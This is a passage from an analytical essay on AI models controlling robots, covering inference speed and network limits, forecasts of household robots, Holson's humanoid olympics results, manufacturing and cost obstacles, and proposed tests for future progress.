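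The system succeeded in 79.13% of episodes, averaging 3.63 calls to Astra and 80.84 seconds per episode. Its success rate was 34.62 percentage points higher than the best published result for a system without privileged information. If each call took as long as Astra's did in NVIDIA's test, the calls would take 67 seconds in all, which could be most of an episode if the arm had to wait for them.

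If a program is written in advance, the robot doesn't have to wait for the model at all. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on ACE-CaP-0, a preprint whose researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for a real two-armed robot with three cameras. Running without live guidance from the model, the programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials, over eight tasks with 30 trials each. This goes further than RHO's frozen programs, which had run only in simulation. The model does its thinking before the robot starts, and that time is spread over every later use of the program.

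### What faster inference would change

Faster inference would help fixed arms first. Suppose a six-minute trial included five minutes of waiting for the model and one minute of movement. A model ten times as fast would finish in a minute and a half, about Dream-1's time. Further speed-ups could save at most another half minute, because the rest would be movement.

To keep a legged robot balanced, a general-purpose model would have to reply about 200 to 400 times faster, which means halving its reply time eight to nine times. If reply times halved every year, a model could do this by about 2035. Berman and colleagues expect inference to keep getting faster but give no date. Developers also tend to use extra speed for longer reasoning, which raises a model's scores but increases its reply time again.

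A better harness can reduce the number of replies only when the model can predict what its next few moves will do. The model can send five moves at once to carry a block through empty air. When it pushes a half-full cup, the second push depends on how far the first one moved the cup, so it has to look in between or leave the pushing to a faster policy. Better harnesses will therefore help most with tasks that involve little contact, which LLMs already do best.

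### What has to stay on the robot

Distance limits how quickly a remote model can respond, however fast its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre more than 1,200 km away could not answer within 12 milliseconds even if the model ran instantly. This travel time hardly matters for a robot arm whose model takes several seconds to reply.

Any robot that relies on a remote model has to cope with lost connections. A service that works 99.9% of the time is still down for about 43 minutes a month, possibly all at once. A fixed arm can wait for the connection to return, but a humanoid on a staircase can't. A late command can be as dangerous as a missing one, since the scene may have changed after the model chose it. The robot also needs software that discards commands past a certain age.

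Zeyu Shen wants a small local model as a backup, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. This model could be much weaker than Astra, because it only has to keep the robot upright, finish or abandon the current movement, and bring the robot to a safe stop. Small models also improve as companies train them to imitate larger ones, so robots may eventually carry abilities that only a data centre can provide today. But the strongest model at any given time will probably still be too large to fit on board, so a robot that needs it will depend on its connection.

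## What forecasters expect of robots, and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of useful robots differ by many years, partly because some forecasters predict when a robot will be able to do a task in a video, while others predict when people will buy one. A robot that folds a shirt in a short video may still be too slow, too expensive or too dependent on its network connection for anyone to buy.

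### Dates for useful robots

In September 2026, Gao Yang, co-founder and chief scientist of the Chinese company Spirit AI, told Reuters that he expects a breakthrough comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 around mid-2027. He expects robots to do simple jobs in commercial services in about two years and to enter homes in at least eight years. Investors have put over $670 million into Spirit AI since 2024, so Gao benefits if people expect a breakthrough soon. His date for homes is more credible because it does nothing to attract investors. He also admits that his robots struggle to unscrew bottle caps and to do unfamiliar tasks. Even the breakthrough might not lead quickly to a product, since ChatGPT came out more than two years after GPT-3.

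The claim that robots are "at least five years behind" language models comes from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) attributes it to one speaker, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the chipmaker Moore Threads. He said that most VLAs have around 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3, and that many teams train them on a few dozen chips. He thinks the next breakthroughs will need thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which his company sells. Parameter count is a poor measure of the lag, because developers keep VLAs small for speed. Other experts at the conference estimated that large-scale deployment was three to eight years away, depending on the application.

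Forecasting sites pool the guesses of people with less at stake. In Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, the robot must be able to learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%, up from about 45% the previous October. The price condition is easy to meet, because Unitree's G1 humanoid already costs $13,500. A robot could also meet both conditions and still be unreliable. For a reliable, general household robot, the median date on Metaculus in October 2025 was August 2032, based on only 53 forecasters.

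On Manifold, where people bet play money, traders in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 67% in January 2025 and 49% that December. Both figures predate the strong results that general-purpose models achieved on robots in autumn 2026.

Two roboticists at Robust AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, have also given dates. Benjie Holson discussed his forecast in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company, reviewed his own predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

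| Forecaster | Forecast made | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | September 2026 | Robots in homes | 2034 at the earliest |
| Holson | July 2026 | Home robots | 2032 at the earliest |
| Brooks | January 2018 | A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 at the earliest, 2035 for an affordable one |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | A reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (median) |
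| Manifold users | December 2025 | A reliable, general household robot | 49% chance before 2030 |

The roboticists' dates are the earliest they consider possible, while the Metaculus date is a midpoint, so Gao and Holson are more cautious than the Metaculus forecasters. Brooks now thinks even his own dates may be too early, because no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can cope with the clutter, steps and narrow paths of an ordinary home.

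The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines the term by non-physical work only, so the date is not a forecast about robots.

### Holson's challenges

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Holson set robots 15 household tasks, one each for bronze, silver and gold in five events. He chose tasks he thought would need new techniques. He expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half, except for hanging up a dress shirt, which he put 3 to 10 years away. At the time, he thought home robots were at least 15 years off.

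Nearly all the tasks fell within about three months.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Unlock a door with a key: Physical Intelligence |
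| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Robots therefore met 12 of the 15 challenges, and Physical Intelligence's robots met ten of those. Scientific American credits the company with 11, presumably counting the orange. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) doesn't count it, because the robot broke the rules by peeling the orange with a metal tool. Using the key was also a partial success, because Holson wanted the robot to catch the keys in one hand and use them without help from the other, and no one has claimed that version.

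The company met the challenges by training its latest model further on each task, using under nine hours of new data for most. Some of its robots were arms fixed in place. The average success rate was 52%. That was enough to win medals because Holson required only one uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot working by itself and taking at most ten times as long as he did. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

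Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and that turning a sock inside out needed a hand with many fingers, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and two-fingered grippers. A camera near the fingers shows the rubber fingertips deforming or the knife pressing into the bread, so the model can roughly estimate the force. This weakens Brooks's argument that robots can't learn dexterity without touch, though a robot that fails half the time doesn't refute his forecast that dexterity in real use will remain poor beyond 2036.

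Because of the episode, Holson cut his minimum estimate for home robots from 15 years to six. He did not cut it further because he doubts that the skills would still work with a different table, lighting or sock. He thinks each step towards general skill takes about ten times as much data. If so, a task that took nine hours of recordings would need 90 hours for the first step and 900 for the next.

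Some readers complained that the robots had waved the sponge around without cleaning much. Holson therefore asked for a ketchup spill to be wiped up without residue in his harder second set of challenges, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. He also added tasks that require speed, such as catching a thrown egg. He stopped requiring videos at normal speed, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to post them.

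### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Brooks's 2018 predictions are the best counterexample, because people at the time considered them pessimistic. He predicted that a laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door no earlier than 2025, and that such robots would be in use no earlier than 2028. In 2019, a carmaker and a humanoid robot company released a film of a humanoid delivering a parcel up three steps. Seven years later, Brooks sees no plausible demonstration of the delivery he described, and expects real use to take much longer than he had predicted. He has also seen no repeatable demonstration of a robot that helps an elderly person wash, use the toilet or get out of bed. He says he was far too optimistic in expecting governments to fund the research needed.

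Brooks marks most of his predictions as accurate, but "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right when progress is slow, because they fail only if something arrives before the given date. His record is therefore better evidence that other people's dates were too early than that his own were right.

Manufacturers' plans have also exceeded their sales. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that Agility Robotics' factory makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, against a stated target of 10,000.

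Sceptics have made mistakes too. The State of AI Report, an annual survey from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find customers, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* concludes that investors were paying for the possibility of a breakthrough, and that companies may still struggle to find customers. Rising investment is therefore weak evidence that robots are useful.

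### A video, a test score and a paying customer

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rate robot tasks on a five-step scale from early research to "production deployment", meaning commercial use with proven economic value. They put inserting small objects, including Physical Intelligence's gold-medal key, on the second-lowest step. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and nobody had shown it opening a lock it hadn't trained on. It turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

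A benchmark score is better evidence of reliability than a video because it counts failures as well as successes. But the testers choose the tasks and often run them in a simulator, where parts don't wear out and the surroundings don't change unexpectedly. We can't tell from Claude Fable 5.2's 64.9% on RoboDojo how often a robot it controlled would need a technician.

The robots that customers already pay for mostly do narrower jobs. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers for Gap, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that machines like it are over 99% reliable. In three months, DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, who accepted 99% of them. Neither job requires the robot to work in an unfamiliar home.

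Experts who agree on what robots are doing can still disagree about whether a forecast has come true. Rivière and Denain count food delivery by robot as a pilot deployment, because robots complete real deliveries for paying customers. Brooks objects that each delivery needs at least three people, one to load the robot, one to unload it and one to take over remotely when it gets stuck. He makes the same objection to Waymo's taxis. Holson uses Waymo to show how long the last stage takes. Its cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

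### What a better robot brain would leave unsolved

In 2025, an anonymous roboticist told ChinaTalk that someone who solved the general robot brain tomorrow would be "only about 20% of the way" to any real impact. The number is surely a rough guess, but there are several reasons to take the point seriously.

The first is manufacturing. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Each one needs dozens of reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest kinds of reducer, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

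Denain and Rivière think that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 5 to 10 million. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 3 million over three years, factories would make about 3.1 million humanoids in total, for all purposes. Yet the 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sales for domestic tasks alone before 2031.

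Cost and trade are further obstacles. ChinaTalk found that the best robot hands on show at the November conference in Austin cost $50,000 each. Rivière and Denain think a robot that reliably did laundry and cleaning could open a large consumer market at around $20,000, a fifth of the price of two such hands. American manufacturers depend on China for the magnets in their motors, and a rule that the Federal Communications Commission issued in July 2026 blocks imports of new foreign humanoids and robot dogs. The head of China's humanoid standards committee told the conference in Beijing that companies also repeat one another's work because robots differ in their sensors, commands and data formats.

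Safety may delay home robots longest. A humanoid that stumbles has to swing a leg forward very fast, which is dangerous for anyone nearby, and one that loses power falls over. Holson therefore prefers a wheeled base with arms. Wheeled robots also last 10 to 20 hours on a battery, compared with about two for quadrupeds.

Robots in use also need people to support them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up and stationary cars blocked intersections. A company with 100,000 home robots could face a similar backlog after a faulty update.

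These obstacles matter least for arms in factories. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, so better software could reach them sooner. Software can also make up for simple hardware, as it did with Physical Intelligence's grippers. The 20% figure is therefore more plausible for humanoids in homes than for arms on a workbench.

### Results that would separate the positions

Four results would test these forecasts, and the disputes behind them, better than another video.

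1. By the end of 2027, one model, fixed before the test, completes at least 10 of Holson's original 15 tasks with 90% success over 50 attempts each, in rooms and with objects it has never encountered. An outside judge scores the attempts. Gao's breakthrough should make this possible, while Brooks's view of dexterity implies that robots will fall well short.

2. By the end of 2027, a general-purpose model with no trained robot policy beneath it fits unfamiliar parts together on a real arm in at least 80 of 100 attempts, in no more than twice the time a specialised model takes. GPT-6 Astra managed 2 of 20 with a puzzle piece in September 2026. Success would support Isola's idea of a model that uses a robot as it uses a computer. Failure would support Shen's doubts about such models.

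3. By the end of 2029, at least 1,000 households pay for a robot that does their laundry and cleans their kitchen for 90 days, completing 90% of jobs without anyone stepping in, whether remotely or in the home. The Manifold traders gave a reliable household robot about an even chance by then. Gao and Holson's dates imply that it won't happen.

4. By the end of 2030, at least 100,000 robots of any shape, each running a general learned model, do paid work handling objects. Spirit AI had tens of its robots on production lines in September 2026. If robots passed either of the first two tests but missed this target, the roboticist who spoke to ChinaTalk would look right. Factories could make far more than 100,000 robots by then, so the likelier obstacles would be cost, safety and upkeep.
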